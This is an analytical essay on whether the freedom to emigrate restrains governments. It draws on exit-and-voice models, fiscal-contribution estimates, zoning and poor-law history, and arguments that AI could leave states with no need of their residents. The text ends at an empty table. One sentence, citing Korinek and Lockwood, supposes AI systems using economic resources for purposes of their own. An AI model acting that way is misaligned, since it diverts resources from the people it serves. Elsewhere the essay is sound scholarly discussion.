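# Whether the freedom to leave restrains governments that gain nothing from their residents

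## How the threat of leaving is supposed to restrain a government

People who dislike how a government treats them can sometimes move out of its reach. Since the eighteenth century, economists and political theorists have argued that this possibility protects even those who never move, because a government that loses residents also loses their taxes, labour and businesses. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1978) traces the argument to Montesquieu, who thought that bills of exchange had compelled princes to govern more wisely because merchants could use them to send their wealth abroad unseen. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot extended the argument from money to people, writing that the refuge open to Europeans in America would oblige European governments to be just. The argument holds only if the government would rather keep the person who threatens to go,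 a condition its early advocates seldom stated.

### Towns that compete for households

The best-known modern version of this argument began as a response to a problem with public goods, the services such as defence or policing that people in an area share. Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had argued that no market can determine how much of them to supply, because each person does best by understating what a service is worth to him and leaving others to pay. The American economist Charles Tiebout (1956) replied in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that this is true of national governments but need not be true of towns. A family choosing a suburb compares schools, parks, police and taxes, and settles where the combination suits it best. Its decision to move or stay reveals what it wants, much as a shopper's choices do, and a town that serves its households badly loses them to another.

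Tiebout made seven assumptions:

1. Households can move freely, and they go to the town that suits them best.
2. They know what every town taxes and spends, and they act on the differences.
3. There are many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody to a place. Everyone might as well be living on dividends.
5. One town's services neither help nor harm the neighbouring towns.
6. Each package of services has a best population, at which the cost per resident is lowest, because something such as land or beach is in fixed supply.
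7. Towns below their best population try to attract residents, towns above it try to shed them, and towns at it try to stay as they are.

Any influence that residents have over a town depends on Tiebout's seventh assumption. His example is a seaside town whose best population is 13,000. Below that number, each newcomer helps to spread the costs, so the town has a reason to please people. At 13,000 it no longer has that reason, and above 13,000 it benefits when someone leaves. Tiebout found it hard to imagine a town trying to get rid of people, since no alderman would admit that the city was too big, but he could easily imagine one keeping people out through zoning rules and quiet agreements among estate agents. Because he assumed that everyone lives on dividends, his towns don't need anybody's labour and want residents only to share the costs.

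In the strict model, each town's taxes and services are fixed and households sort themselves among the towns, so bad officials play little part in it. Tiebout mentioned the threat of leaving as a discipline on officials only in a footnote, where a city manager whose taxes are higher than those of similar towns soon loses his job. Later economists made this idea central to the theory. On their reading, which Caplan sums up in *Tiebout Was Wrong… but Why?*, market forces would tightly constrain even a local autocrat.

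Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, worked out a rigorous version of Tiebout's model and found that its conclusions hold only under very special assumptions, which make local public goods essentially private. Under weaker assumptions, the towns may never reach a stable pattern, or may reach one in which some people could still gain at nobody's expense.

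Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, makes the simpler objection that mayors gain nothing from cutting costs. The owner of a firm who finds a cheaper way to do something keeps the savings, but a mayor's pay has almost no connection with how well the town is run. Caplan compares local government to a large class taking a quiz that does not count towards the grade, where there are plenty of competitors but nobody studies. The wish to be re-elected may restrain mayors, but that restraint depends on elections, with all their familiar failings, and the threat of leaving was supposed to work without them. Caplan also points out that there are not many towns of childless people with very low taxes and no schools to pay for, as there would be if towns really competed.

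A resident's value to the town treasury can therefore differ greatly from their value to the officials who run the town, and only their value to the officials will change what those officials do. Departures may still have an effect.

### Exit and voice

The usual vocabulary for these questions comes from Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. A person unhappy with a firm, a club or a state can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. For states, exit means moving to another jurisdiction, and voice includes voting, petitions, strikes and protest. Hirschman thought that economists had overlooked voice and political scientists had overlooked exit. He also saw that the two can work against each other, since people who leave are no longer there to complain. He noted that those who remain may feel nothing except "good riddance"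 when somebody leaves a group after a quarrel.

### A game between one citizen and one government

Hirschman never said exactly when a government would give way. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) answered this in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* by turning his ideas into a game. Before the game starts, the government has taken something from a citizen, such as money, property or perhaps a civil right, that is worth 1 to whoever holds it. The citizen then has three choices.

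The resident can leave, which gives her a payoff of E, while the government keeps what it took, worth 1. She can stay and accept the loss, which gives her 0. The government then gets 1 plus L, the value it places on keeping her, whether for her taxes, her vote or the appearance of consent. Or she can protest, which lowers her payoff by c. The government then either returns what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave or stay.

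Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of support as exit, including moving one's savings or voting for the opposition, but the game works the same way if exit means only moving away. Suppose leaving is worth 0.5 to the citizen and protesting lowers her payoff by 0.2. The table gives the payoffs for three values of L. The last value is negative, which the original game does not cover.

| How the game ends | Citizen | Government, L = 3 | Government, L = 0.4 | Government, L = −0.5 |
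|---|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She stays and accepts the loss | 0 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| She protests and gets the benefit back | 0.8 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| She protests in vain and leaves | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She protests in vain and stays | −0.2 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Solving the game means working backward from the last move. When L = 3, the citizen leaves if the government ignores her protest, because leaving gives her 0.3 and staying gives her −0.2. The government can foresee this, so it gives back what it took, which brings it 3, instead of ignoring her, which would bring it 1. The citizen can foresee that response, so she protests and gets back what the government took. This gives her 0.8, compared with 0.5 for leaving at once and 0 for staying silent.

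Now let L be 0.4. The citizen's threat to leave if ignored is as real as before, but the government gets 1 by ignoring her and only 0.4 by giving way, so it ignores her. She knows that it will, and protesting first would only leave her worse off, so she leaves straight away. The government loses something when she goes, since it would have had 1.4 if she had stayed and put up with the loss, but not enough to make returning the benefit worthwhile.

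A third citizen has nowhere good to go, so leaving is worth −0.5 to her. The government values her highly, with L = 3. If it ignores her protest, she will stay because leaving would be worse, and the government will have both the benefit and the citizen, worth 4 together. It has no reason to settle for keeping only the citizen, worth 3, so she stays silent from the start.

Clark and colleagues call a government dependent on a citizen if L is greater than 1, meaning that it values keeping her more than what it could take from her. Otherwise it is autonomous. The citizen has a credible exit threat if E is greater than 0, meaning that she is better off leaving than staying and accepting the loss. Their main result is that a government gives way only if it is dependent and the threat is credible. Even then, if leaving is worth more to her than a successful protest (E greater than 1 − c), she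 leaves without protesting, as wealthy people under repressive regimes often do.

A government can depend on some citizens or groups and not on others. It may need its bankers but not its farmhands, for example. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, may not need most of its population.

In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit, and protest also lowers the government's payoff. When L = 3 and the citizen can leave, the government does not take the benefit, because she would protest and it would have to yield. When L = 0.4, it takes the benefit and lets her leave. So when the restraint works, there may be neither protest nor departure. But people may also be quiet because they cannot leave, so Clark and colleagues warn against treating quiet as evidence that a government is autonomous. East Germany's government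 looked autonomous until a border opened in 1989.

### When the government gains from a departure

Clark and colleagues assume throughout their paper that L is greater than zero. An autonomous government in their game may not value a citizen much, but it always prefers that she stay. Some residents cost a government more than they bring it, and for them L is below zero. The paper doesn't cover such residents, but the game can be extended to them without changing its structure.

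Suppose L is −0.5. If the citizen stays and accepts her loss, the government gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If she leaves, it gets 1, so she is threatening to do what the government would prefer. Returning the benefit would leave the government with −0.5, the worst result in the column, so no protest of the kind in this game will persuade it to return the benefit.

The government now also has a motive to drive residents away. Suppose a resident would rather stay even after the loss, because staying is worth 0 to her and leaving is worth −0.2. The government can make her life worse by 0.3, by closing a clinic or sending the police round, but doing so lowers its own payoff by 0.1. Staying is then worth −0.3 to her, so she leaves. The government ends with 0.9 instead of the 0.5 it would have had if she stayed. It gains whenever driving her away reduces its payoff by less than 0.5, the amount it loses by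 her presence.

The government could also pay her to leave. A payment of 0.25 would make leaving slightly better for her than staying, and the government would end with 0.75. It would end with 0.9 if it harassed her instead, so with these numbers it does better by harassing her. If courts or newspapers raised the cost of harassment from 0.1 to 0.3, it would do better by paying her. Any bargaining power such a resident has comes from her ability to refuse to leave, and she keeps it only as long as the government cannot remove her by force.

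*The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer 2005) describes politicians who behaved in much this way. James Michael Curley, mayor of Boston four times in the first half of the twentieth century, drew his support from the poorer Irish, while the richer Protestants of English descent always voted against him. He gave Irish neighbourhoods parks, bathhouses and city jobs, let the old centre decay, and insulted the Anglo-Saxons in speech after speech. In the paper's model, a mayor taxes the group that opposes him and gives the money, minus some waste, to the group that supports him. The opponents start to leave, and his supporters become a larger share of the remaining voters. The policy can help him win elections even if it makes both groups poorer. It helps him most when his opponents move readily, so easy exit encourages the bad government it was supposed to discourage.

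The evidence for Curley's motives is better than the evidence for his effect. Boston's population grew by 19.5% between 1910 and 1950, compared with 63.9% for the United States, but streetcars and then automobiles were drawing people to the suburbs anyway. Glaeser and Shleifer are also cautious about Detroit under Coleman Young, where they cannot be sure that the mayor meant to drive white residents out. They give a plausible reason why Irish-American mayors of New York did not copy Curley. New York covered 303 square miles and Boston 48, and it is much harder to push people over a distant boundary.

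The Bostonians whom Curley wanted gone were among the city's richer taxpayers, but L was negative for them because of how they voted. A resident's net fiscal contribution, the taxes she pays minus the public spending she causes, is therefore only part of her value to a government.

### Taxes, land and rights

People with lower incomes are not necessarily less protected against income taxes, even though they take less away with them when they leave. Clark and colleagues also give a version of the game in which the government raises a citizen's tax rate and she needs one period, say a year, to move. The government can either keep the high rate, collect it once and lose her, or return to the low rate and collect a smaller amount every year.

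The choice depends on the government's patience, which economists express as a discount factor: the value today of one unit of revenue due next year. Take an income of 100, a low rate of 20% and a high rate of 50%. Insisting on the high rate yields 50, once. Returning to the low rate yields 20 a year for good, which is worth 20 divided by (1 − discount factor) today. With a discount factor of 0.9 that comes to 200, and the government backs down. With 0.5 it comes to 40, and the government takes its 50 and lets her go. The two are equal at 0.6. In general the government keeps the low rate if

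discount factor ≥ 1 − (low rate ÷ high rate),

and 1 − 20/50 is 0.6.

The condition does not depend on income. If a resident earns 10, the government compares collecting 5 once with collecting 2 a year, and the dividing line is again 0.6 because both amounts have shrunk in the same proportion. A resident whose income has collapsed is therefore as safe from the higher rate as she was before, so long as she could do better elsewhere than under that rate.

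Her income cancels out of the comparison only if she costs the government nothing. Suppose her public services cost 15 a year. At an income of 100, the government then chooses between gaining 5 a year while she stays and gaining 35 once before she leaves, and the level of patience it needs to prefer keeping her rises to about 0.86. At an income of 75, the low tax rate only just covers her services, so the government has no reason to keep her, however patient it is.

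A resident is in greater danger of losing things whose value does not depend on her income. Suppose she owns land worth 300 to the government and would move abroad if it were seized, and the discount factor is 0.9. While she earns 200, she pays 40 a year at the low tax rate. Those payments are worth 400 to the government, so it leaves the land alone. If her earnings fall to 100, her future taxes are worth only 200, and the government takes the land, even though it would not have raised her tax rate at either income.

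Land is especially exposed because its owner cannot take it to another country. Adam Smith, in a passage on taxation that Hirschman quotes, contrasted it with capital, which its owner can move abroad. Rights are exposed because a ruler who silences a critic or cancels an election gains a safer hold on power, and that gain does not shrink when the critic loses her job.

### When people cannot leave

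If Clark and colleagues are right, people with no way out have no influence either. Gehlbach's earlier model, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, points in the same direction. In it, voice gives an organisation's members a share of the surplus from avoiding exit, and the leaders' part of that surplus disappears if they lose nothing when a member leaves. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa (2022) objects that both models leave out the hardest part of politics, which is how scattered people come to act together. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they treat this problem as absent or already solved.

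Schoppa claims that people organise against a government more readily when leaving is hard. His example is a dictator who wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. Nobody can do without water, and if nobody can get it more cheaply somewhere else, the increase hits everyone at once and nobody can escape it. A few people protest, others see that they are not alone, and a small movement can suddenly become very large. The networks through which people recruit one another also grow best where neighbours stay put for years. If leaving is fairly easy, the most discontented go and the rest never organise.

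Schoppa adds that rulers learn from protest as well as feel threatened by it. A ruler who does not know how much people can bear may increase their burden in steps and retreat at the first sign of unrest, long before anyone could overthrow him. Schoppa therefore expects governments to respond well when leaving is very easy, badly across a wide range of cases in between, and well again when leaving is impossible. His argument is about mechanisms, and he calls for experiments and observational studies to test it.

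Schoppa's rulers often listen to their people because they share an interest with them, such as next year's harvest or the next election. A government that gains nothing from a group has no such interest in it, but the nuisance of organised protest might still move it. In Clark and colleagues' game, a protest costs the government the same whether or not it gives way, so the cost cannot affect its choice. Suppose instead, going beyond both papers, that people who cannot leave keep protesting until they get the benefit back, and that holding out costs the government 1.2. With L = 0.4, the government is left with 0.4 if it gives way and 1 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.2 if it holds out, so it gives way, even though it would have ignored these people's threat to leave. It also gives way with L = −0.5, since −0.5 is better than −0.7. L is part of both payoffs, so the choice depends only on whether the protest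 costs more than the benefit is worth.

With L = −0.5, however, the government can also end the protest by expelling the protesters. That leaves it with 1 minus the cost of the expulsion, so it will prefer expulsion to giving way as long as that cost is below 1.5.

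## Residents who cost more than they pay

When a government would rather be without a resident, it is usually because she costs more in public services than she pays in tax. Her net fiscal contribution is then negative, either for a single year or over her whole life. A government that goes by this figure will compete hard for some people and try to avoid others.

### One life in the public accounts

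The Migration Advisory Committee's *The Fiscal Impact of Immigration* (2025) calculates the figure for the United Kingdom. The committee, which advises the British government, took the taxes and public spending of 2022/23, left out interest on the national debt, and divided the rest among residents by age. Some items are easy to assign, such as school spending, which goes to school-age children, and income tax, which depends on income. Others require judgement. The committee assumes that firms pass corporation tax on to their customers, and it divides the cost of defence equally among residents of all ages.

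The table adds up these figures for an average resident who lives to 85, assuming taxes and spending stay as they were in 2022/23. The last column leaves out shared services such as defence, policing and roads.

| Age | Net contribution with shared services | Net contribution without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | −£275,000 | −£181,000 |
| 20 to 59 | +£414,000 | +£603,000 |
| 60 to 84 | −£279,000 | −£160,000 |
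| Whole life | −£140,000 | +£262,000 |

This resident pays about £14,300 a year more than she costs in her forties, but in her eighties she costs £22,600 a year more than she pays, mostly because of her pension and health care.

Whether she pays more than she costs over her lifetime depends on how shared services, worth about £4,700 a year, are counted. She can be charged the average cost, which is an equal share of the total, or the marginal cost, which is only what her presence adds. For defence the marginal cost may be nothing, since the army costs the same with or without her. The committee's one reason to charge her for it anyway is that defence budgets tend to grow with the economy, and an extra worker makes the economy bigger. Extra people also wear out roads and keep the police busier, so the marginal cost of those services is above zero but probably below the average.

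A government should use a person's marginal cost to judge whether it would gain from that person's departure. It cannot use marginal costs for everyone at once, because about £320 billion of spending would then not be assigned to anyone.

Wages matter even more. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), assumes in its *Supplementary forecast information release* (2025) that a migrant earning half the national average pays 22% of an average resident's taxes, because she has less income and pays a lower rate on it. A migrant earning 30% above the average pays 144%. Applied to the life in the table, with shared services included, these ratios give about −£1.08 million for the low earner and +£390,000 for the high earner. The first figure overstates the low earner's cost, because the OBR assumes that every tax rises with income as steeply as income tax does.

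A government deciding about someone today has no reason to count what it has already spent on them. The Migration Advisory Committee therefore also makes an estimate that covers only future years and discounts future money by 3% a year. By this estimate, the average 25-year-old will make a net contribution of £184,000 over the rest of their life. The figure turns negative at 44, and the average 70-year-old will cost £263,000. Without discounting, the average 25-year-old would instead cost £186,000.

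The rich also raise these averages considerably. The top tenth of earners pay just over 60% of income tax, while the median resident, at almost every age, will cost the government at least as much as she pays over the rest of her life.

### Zoning as an entry price

American towns raise much of their money by taxing property and spend much of it on schools. Suppose a town spends $10,000 a year on each household and taxes houses at 2% of their value. A family in a $500,000 house pays $10,000, which covers its cost. A family in a $200,000 house pays $4,000, and its neighbours cover the other $6,000. If families can move freely, as in Tiebout's model of competing towns, poorer families will follow richer ones into their suburbs and build small houses there.

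The economist Bruce Hamilton showed in *Zoning and Property Taxation in a System of Local Governments* (1975) how a town can prevent this. It forbids houses worth less than, say, $500,000, so that every household pays at least as much in property tax as it costs the town. In Hamilton's model, nobody buys a more expensive house than the town requires, because that would mean paying more tax for the same services. Every household therefore pays exactly what it costs, and the town has no fiscal reason to turn away a family that can afford the house or to try to keep one from leaving.

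Real towns rarely set a minimum house price, but Caplan lists rules with a similar effect: height limits, single-family zoning, minimum lot sizes and minimum parking requirements. He cites research finding that regulation has pushed American house prices to roughly double their production cost. But he notes that local schools still transfer large sums from rich to poor and from childless households to families. Hamilton's scheme would prevent these transfers, so actual zoning must only partly achieve what the scheme describes.

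A court case from the same year shows a local government acting on this motive. Mount Laurel, a township in New Jersey, allowed some new flats on condition that few children lived in them. It limited the number of bedrooms and made developers pay the school costs if there were more than 0.3 schoolchildren per flat. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that a growing town could not keep out poorer people to hold down its taxes, and had to make room for its fair share of the region's cheaper housing.

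### Settlement laws, warnings and bus tickets

English parishes were more open about removing people who might cost them more than they paid. From 1601 each parish had to support its own poor from a local property tax. An act of 1662 allowed two magistrates to send a newcomer back to his old parish within forty days of his arrival if he rented property worth less than £10 a year and the parish officers thought he was likely to need relief, even if he hadn't asked for any. In 1795 Parliament finally stopped parishes from removing most people before they applied for help.

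Landowners who controlled a whole parish could also pull down cottages or refuse to build them, so that their farm labourers lived in the next parish and walked to work. The landowners profited from the labourers' work but left the neighbouring parish to support them in sickness and old age. A person's labour can thus be valuable in a place where nobody wants her as a resident.

New England towns had a milder practice called warning out. An official told newcomers to leave, but the warning served mainly to free the town from any duty to support them, and many stayed and found work. *Robert Love's Warnings* (Dayton and Salinger, 2014) follows a Boston official who warned about 4,000 people between 1765 and 1774. If any of them later became poor, the province of Massachusetts, rather than the town, paid for their support.

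Some American cities give homeless people one-way tickets to other towns. *Bussed Out* (2017), an investigation by the Guardian newspaper, counted about 34,000 such journeys between 2011 and 2017 in records from 16 cities and counties. The cities usually asked for a relative or friend at the destination, though some checked only briefly. In the several dozen journeys that the investigation traced, some travellers had settled with their families and were grateful for the ticket, while others were back on the street within weeks. That sample is too small to give a success rate, and few cities had followed people for long enough to know their own.

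In Key West, Florida, homeless people who took a ticket out of town had to agree to lose access to homeless services if they came back. In August 2024, San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, ordered city workers to offer homeless people a ticket out of the city before offering them shelter or housing. A ticket can save a city money even when it doesn't help the traveller, because another town then pays for the shelter bed.

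### The same sum at the border

National governments can estimate a person's contribution before deciding whether to admit her or let her stay. The Migration Advisory Committee estimated it for people who came to Britain on Skilled Worker visas in 2022/23. It matched their visa and tax records to find their earnings, then projected their pay, employment, benefits and health costs until death or departure. In its annual report, the Migration Advisory Committee (2025) used the same method for people who came to join a British or settled partner. The table gives the average lifetime result for each group.

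| Group arriving in 2022/23 | Lifetime net contribution |
|---|---|
| Skilled workers outside health and care | +£689,000 |
| Nurses, doctors and other health staff | +£166,000 |
| Care workers | −£36,000 |
| Adult dependants of health and care workers | −£67,000 |
| Partners of British citizens and settled residents | −£109,000 |

The skilled workers' advantage comes partly from another country having paid for their childhood and schooling, but mostly from their high pay. The best-paid tenth supply 39% of the group's total.

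The committee reports a similar ranking in other countries. In Australia, Varela and colleagues (2021) estimated the lifetime contribution at +A$198,000 for skilled migrants, −A$126,000 for family migrants and −A$400,000 for refugees, compared with −A$85,000 for the whole population. In the Netherlands, van de Beek and colleagues (2024) estimated it at −€400,000 for asylum seekers who came before the age of 70. The committee has not yet modelled refugees in Britain but expects their figure to be clearly negative because fewer of them work and their wages are low.

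A state can improve the balance between what migrants pay and what they cost by admitting them for only part of their lives. Most people on British visas pay visa fees and cannot claim welfare benefits until they gain settlement, the right to stay permanently. The committee therefore considers it almost inevitable that visas which never lead to settlement bring in more than they cost. People on these visas spend working years in Britain, and another country pays for their old age. The committee also thinks it reasonable to refuse groups expected to cost more than they pay, unless there is a clear reason to admit them, such as humanitarian need or the services they provide.

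Britain now applies a version of this reasoning to settlement. Previously, most migrants on eligible visas could apply for it after five years, but the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026) raises the standard wait to ten and shortens it for people who contribute more. Mahmood (2026) set out the terms to Parliament as home secretary in *Earned settlement*. People who earn over £125,000 can apply after three years because, she said, they will contribute £1.5 million over their lifetimes. The wait is five years for those earning over £50,000 and for public servants such as doctors, nurses and teachers.

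A Home Office note, *Estimated lifetime net fiscal costs for care workers and their adult dependants* (2026), put the net cost of those expected to settle between 2026 and 2030 at £9.5 billion. The government had planned to make care workers wait longer to settle, but it restored the five-year path for those who had earned at least £25,000 a year in social care. It did so after what Alencar (2026) describes, in *Mahmood waters down migration rules for care workers in £10bn gamble*, as a backlash from Labour MPs. The consultation had drawn more than 200,000 responses, many of them about care workers, and 73% of the individuals who replied held visas. Mahmood said that the country should recognise people who had cared for the sick and elderly when it badly needed them. Voice therefore succeeded on behalf of a group that the government's own figures showed as a net cost.

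### What the sum leaves out

The Migration Advisory Committee counts the taxes a migrant pays and the services she uses, but not how she affects the taxes other people pay or the services they use. If an engineer's invention creates a hundred jobs, the committee doesn't count the taxes from those jobs. It also doesn't count the gains when a care worker helps a patient leave hospital sooner or lets the patient's daughter return to work. The committee accepts that these effects exist but argues that the ones economists have measured are mostly small. It cites a British study by Dustmann, Frattini and Preston (2013), in which migration lowered wages near the bottom of the scale by about 0.7p an hour and raised them near the top by about 2p. The study is decent evidence about wages but weak evidence about inventions, which are rare and very unequal in value.

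The committee's estimate also leaves out children born to migrants after they arrive. The committee assumes that these children will contribute as much as the average child of British-born parents. Its best evidence comes from Denmark, where Jensen and Manning (2025) found that immigrants' children earn less than other children, but that the gap disappears among children whose parents have similar social and economic backgrounds. Including the children would not necessarily improve the result, because the committee puts the lifetime contribution of an average baby born in Britain in 2022 at −£102,000.

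The rules can also change the contributions they are meant to measure. *Written Evidence submitted by Professor Jonathan Portes* argues that people with a secure right to stay invest more in their skills and move more readily to better jobs, so a longer wait for that right may reduce the tax they pay. Portes, an economist, concedes that there is little British evidence on the size of this effect.

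Whether a government wants such residents also depends on how far ahead it looks. *How does the Office for Budget Responsibility incorporate migration into its forecasts*, a chapter by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, reports an official scenario in which net migration is higher by 200,000 a year. By the fifth year the government borrows about £20 billion a year less, or £13 billion less if it spends enough to keep public services as good as before. The costs of the migrants' pensions and old-age care come decades later. A finance minister worried about the next budget may therefore want migrants who will cost more than they pay over their lifetimes. The IFS advises against basing migration policy mainly on the five-year forecast, and would give more weight to longer-term effects on the budget and to wider economic and social effects.

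### If almost everyone's figure were negative

In a country that funds itself by taxing its residents and roughly balances its budget, residents' net contributions must add up to about zero. In Britain in 2022/23, they averaged −£402 per person. Nearly everyone could cost the state much more than they pay only if the state had a large income that it would keep if residents left, such as oil revenue, or if a handful of people paid almost all the tax.

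If a well-paid engineer moved from Britain to Canada, Britain would lose money and Canada would gain, because she pays more in tax than she costs in public services. She therefore has a government that wants to keep her and somewhere else to go, which are the two conditions for influence in Clark and colleagues' game. If her earnings collapsed, she would lose both, because Britain would have less reason to keep her and Canada would have less reason to admit her. If only Britain stopped needing workers, she could still move to a country that needed them, but if every country stopped needing them, few would have a fiscal reason to take her.

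A government might still treat its own residents well even if they cost more than they pay. The median British resident will already cost the state more than she pays over the rest of her life, and British politicians still want her vote. A foreigner asking to come in can't vote, and has fewer people to speak for her than the care workers had. Countries would therefore probably stop admitting one another's residents before they began to push out their own.

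## The claim that AI will leave governments with no need of their residents

Artificial intelligence could give governments an income that does not depend on who lives in the country. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict that AI systems will eventually do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, and that states will then rely on taxes from the companies that own or use those systems. Such a government, they argue, would have no economic reason to educate its residents, look after them or "keep [them] around".

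Drago and Laine first explain why states and companies treat people well now. People bring in money, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that lives on taxes collects more when its citizens produce more, so it has a reason to build schools and roads, run honest courts and let people speak and trade freely. Similarly, software firms gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because the engineers might otherwise have left for a competitor.

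Many rentier states lack these reasons, because oil brings in the same money whether or not residents can read. Poverty and bad government often follow, a pattern economists call the resource curse, though some oil states, such as Norway and Oman, have treated their people well. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, but AI could do that work. Its rulers also have a reason to develop other industries, because oil, unlike AI, will run out.

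They also suggest that the curse will have taken hold if ordinary rich countries come to rely on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. They report that in 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

### Soldiers, officials and judges

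Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without AI suddenly seizing power, because institutions that now need people would gradually stop needing them. They say a state depends on its people to pay taxes, serve in its security forces, and make and enforce its laws.

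Security forces restrain a government in two ways. It cannot badly mistreat the groups it recruits soldiers and police from, because they might overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order to shoot. Autonomous weapons would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government find and stop a protest before it began.

Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law, and most states could not function if citizens paid taxes and obeyed rules only when forced to. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of the drafting and interpretation of law, which could make the law too complicated for people to understand or challenge without AI help. Governments would have reason to let AI do this work because rival states would be doing the same, AI would cost less than clerks, and an obedient AI official would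 have no convictions or followers that could lead it to defy a ruler.

No state has yet run without people, so the evidence for these claims comes from history. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. These examples make it plausible that rulers treat useful people better, but they cannot show how quickly that treatment would worsen if people stopped being useful, or whether elections and courts would slow the decline.

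Replacing soldiers and police would matter even in a state that still wanted everyone's taxes. In the game between a citizen and a government, people whom the government did not want to keep could still win back what it had taken, which was worth 1, by a protest that did the government 1.2 of harm. If automated policing cut that harm to 0.6, the government would ignore the protest. Automated policing would also make it easier to expel people. Losing tax revenue from residents therefore weakens exit and replacing soldiers weakens voice, and either could happen without the other.

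### How much revenue rests on work today

In 2023, social security contributions supplied 25.5% of tax revenue in the average OECD country and personal income tax supplied 23.7%, or 49.2% together, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Not all of this is tax on labour, because personal income tax also falls on investment income, pensions and benefits (OECD, 2025, special chapter). But consumption taxes supplied another 31.3%, and people pay much of that out of their wages. Corporate tax supplied 11.9%.

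By Drago and Laine's test, the curse had not taken hold by 2023, and governments relied more heavily on their workers the following year. The OECD (2025) reports that social security contributions rose as a share of the economy in 26 of 36 countries between 2023 and 2024, and that governments raised effective tax rates on labour to meet their spending needs.

Governments that rely on taxing wages stand to lose revenue if AI replaces workers. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) puts the tax on a single, childless worker with an average wage at 35.1% of the cost of employing her. The state therefore receives about 35 of every 100 a firm spends on her. Suppose an AI system does her work for 20. If the firm keeps the other 80 as profit and pays 25% tax on it, the state receives 20 from the firm, plus whatever it can collect from the AI supplier. If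 competition forces the firm to cut its prices by 80 instead, there is no extra profit to tax, and the supplier may be in another country. The state may also have to support the worker. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) warns that labour income, which pays for most welfare states, is under pressure from ageing populations and potentially from technology that replaces workers.

### Which taxes would last

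The economists Korinek and Lockwood examine in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* what a government could tax if machines did essentially all valuable work. They describe a period when people earn little but still do most of the consuming, followed by one when AI systems also use much of what the economy produces.

Taxes on labour fail first. Let α be the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

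(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

When ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output if capital receives 40% of income. It falls to 9.5% if capital receives 90%, and to about 1% if capital receives 99%. Reaching these limits would take tax rates of 77% or more, so a real government would collect much less.

A falling share of output does not necessarily mean less money. If AI made the economy ten times larger, 9.5% of the new output would be about twice as much as 46% of the old. Korinek and Lockwood accept that total wages could rise or fall.

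Consumption taxes last longer because they fall on spending, not just wages. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a steady consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. A tax that adds 25% to prices takes 20% of everything people spend, whether they earned it or inherited it. When wages disappear, people who own capital still pay the tax when they spend. It also leaves them free to save and invest, whereas a tax on the ordinary return to capital would discourage the investment that future output depends on. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States could replace all its present taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5%. At much higher rates, evasion and the temptation to make things at home would become serious problems.

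Even this tax would fail if the economy's output stopped going to human consumers. A few owners might already have everything they wanted and reinvest nearly all their profits, or AI systems might use resources for purposes of their own. The government would then have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking too much now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. Suppose 100 units of capital remain after the AI systems' own use. The government takes 4 for people to live on, and the other 96 are reinvested. If those 96 grow by 20%, the government can take about 4.6 the next year.

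Korinek and Lockwood show that a government could support its people when nobody has a job. They assume it would want to, since the planner in their model sets taxes to make people as well off as possible. Drago and Laine doubt that a government would still have that aim.

### A resident who lives on a transfer

A consumption tax can make residents look like taxpayers when they contribute nothing. Suppose a woman without a job receives $20,000 a year from the state and spends all of it. With a 25% tax added to prices, she buys goods worth $16,000 and pays $4,000 in tax. The state records the $4,000 as revenue, but it came from the $20,000 the state gave her. If she emigrates, the state loses $4,000 in tax and saves $20,000 in payments.

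Raising the tax does not change her position. At 100%, she buys goods worth $10,000 and pays $10,000 in tax, so she appears to pay more than twice as much. All that has happened is that the state has cut the real value of her transfer. Its net cost is always

transfer ÷ (1 + tax rate),

which is the value of the goods she receives, before counting her schools, health care and other public services.

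Her neighbour also spends $20,000 a year, but receives it as dividends from foreign companies. He pays the same $4,000 in tax, and the state would not have that money without him. If he moves, he takes his spending and the tax on it to another country.

### Less, nothing, or a cost

"People will matter less to the state" can mean that residents yield less revenue, yield none, or cost the state money. A resident's threat to leave has a different effect in each case. The table uses invented annual figures.

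| Resident | Tax paid | Public spending on her | Net fiscal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
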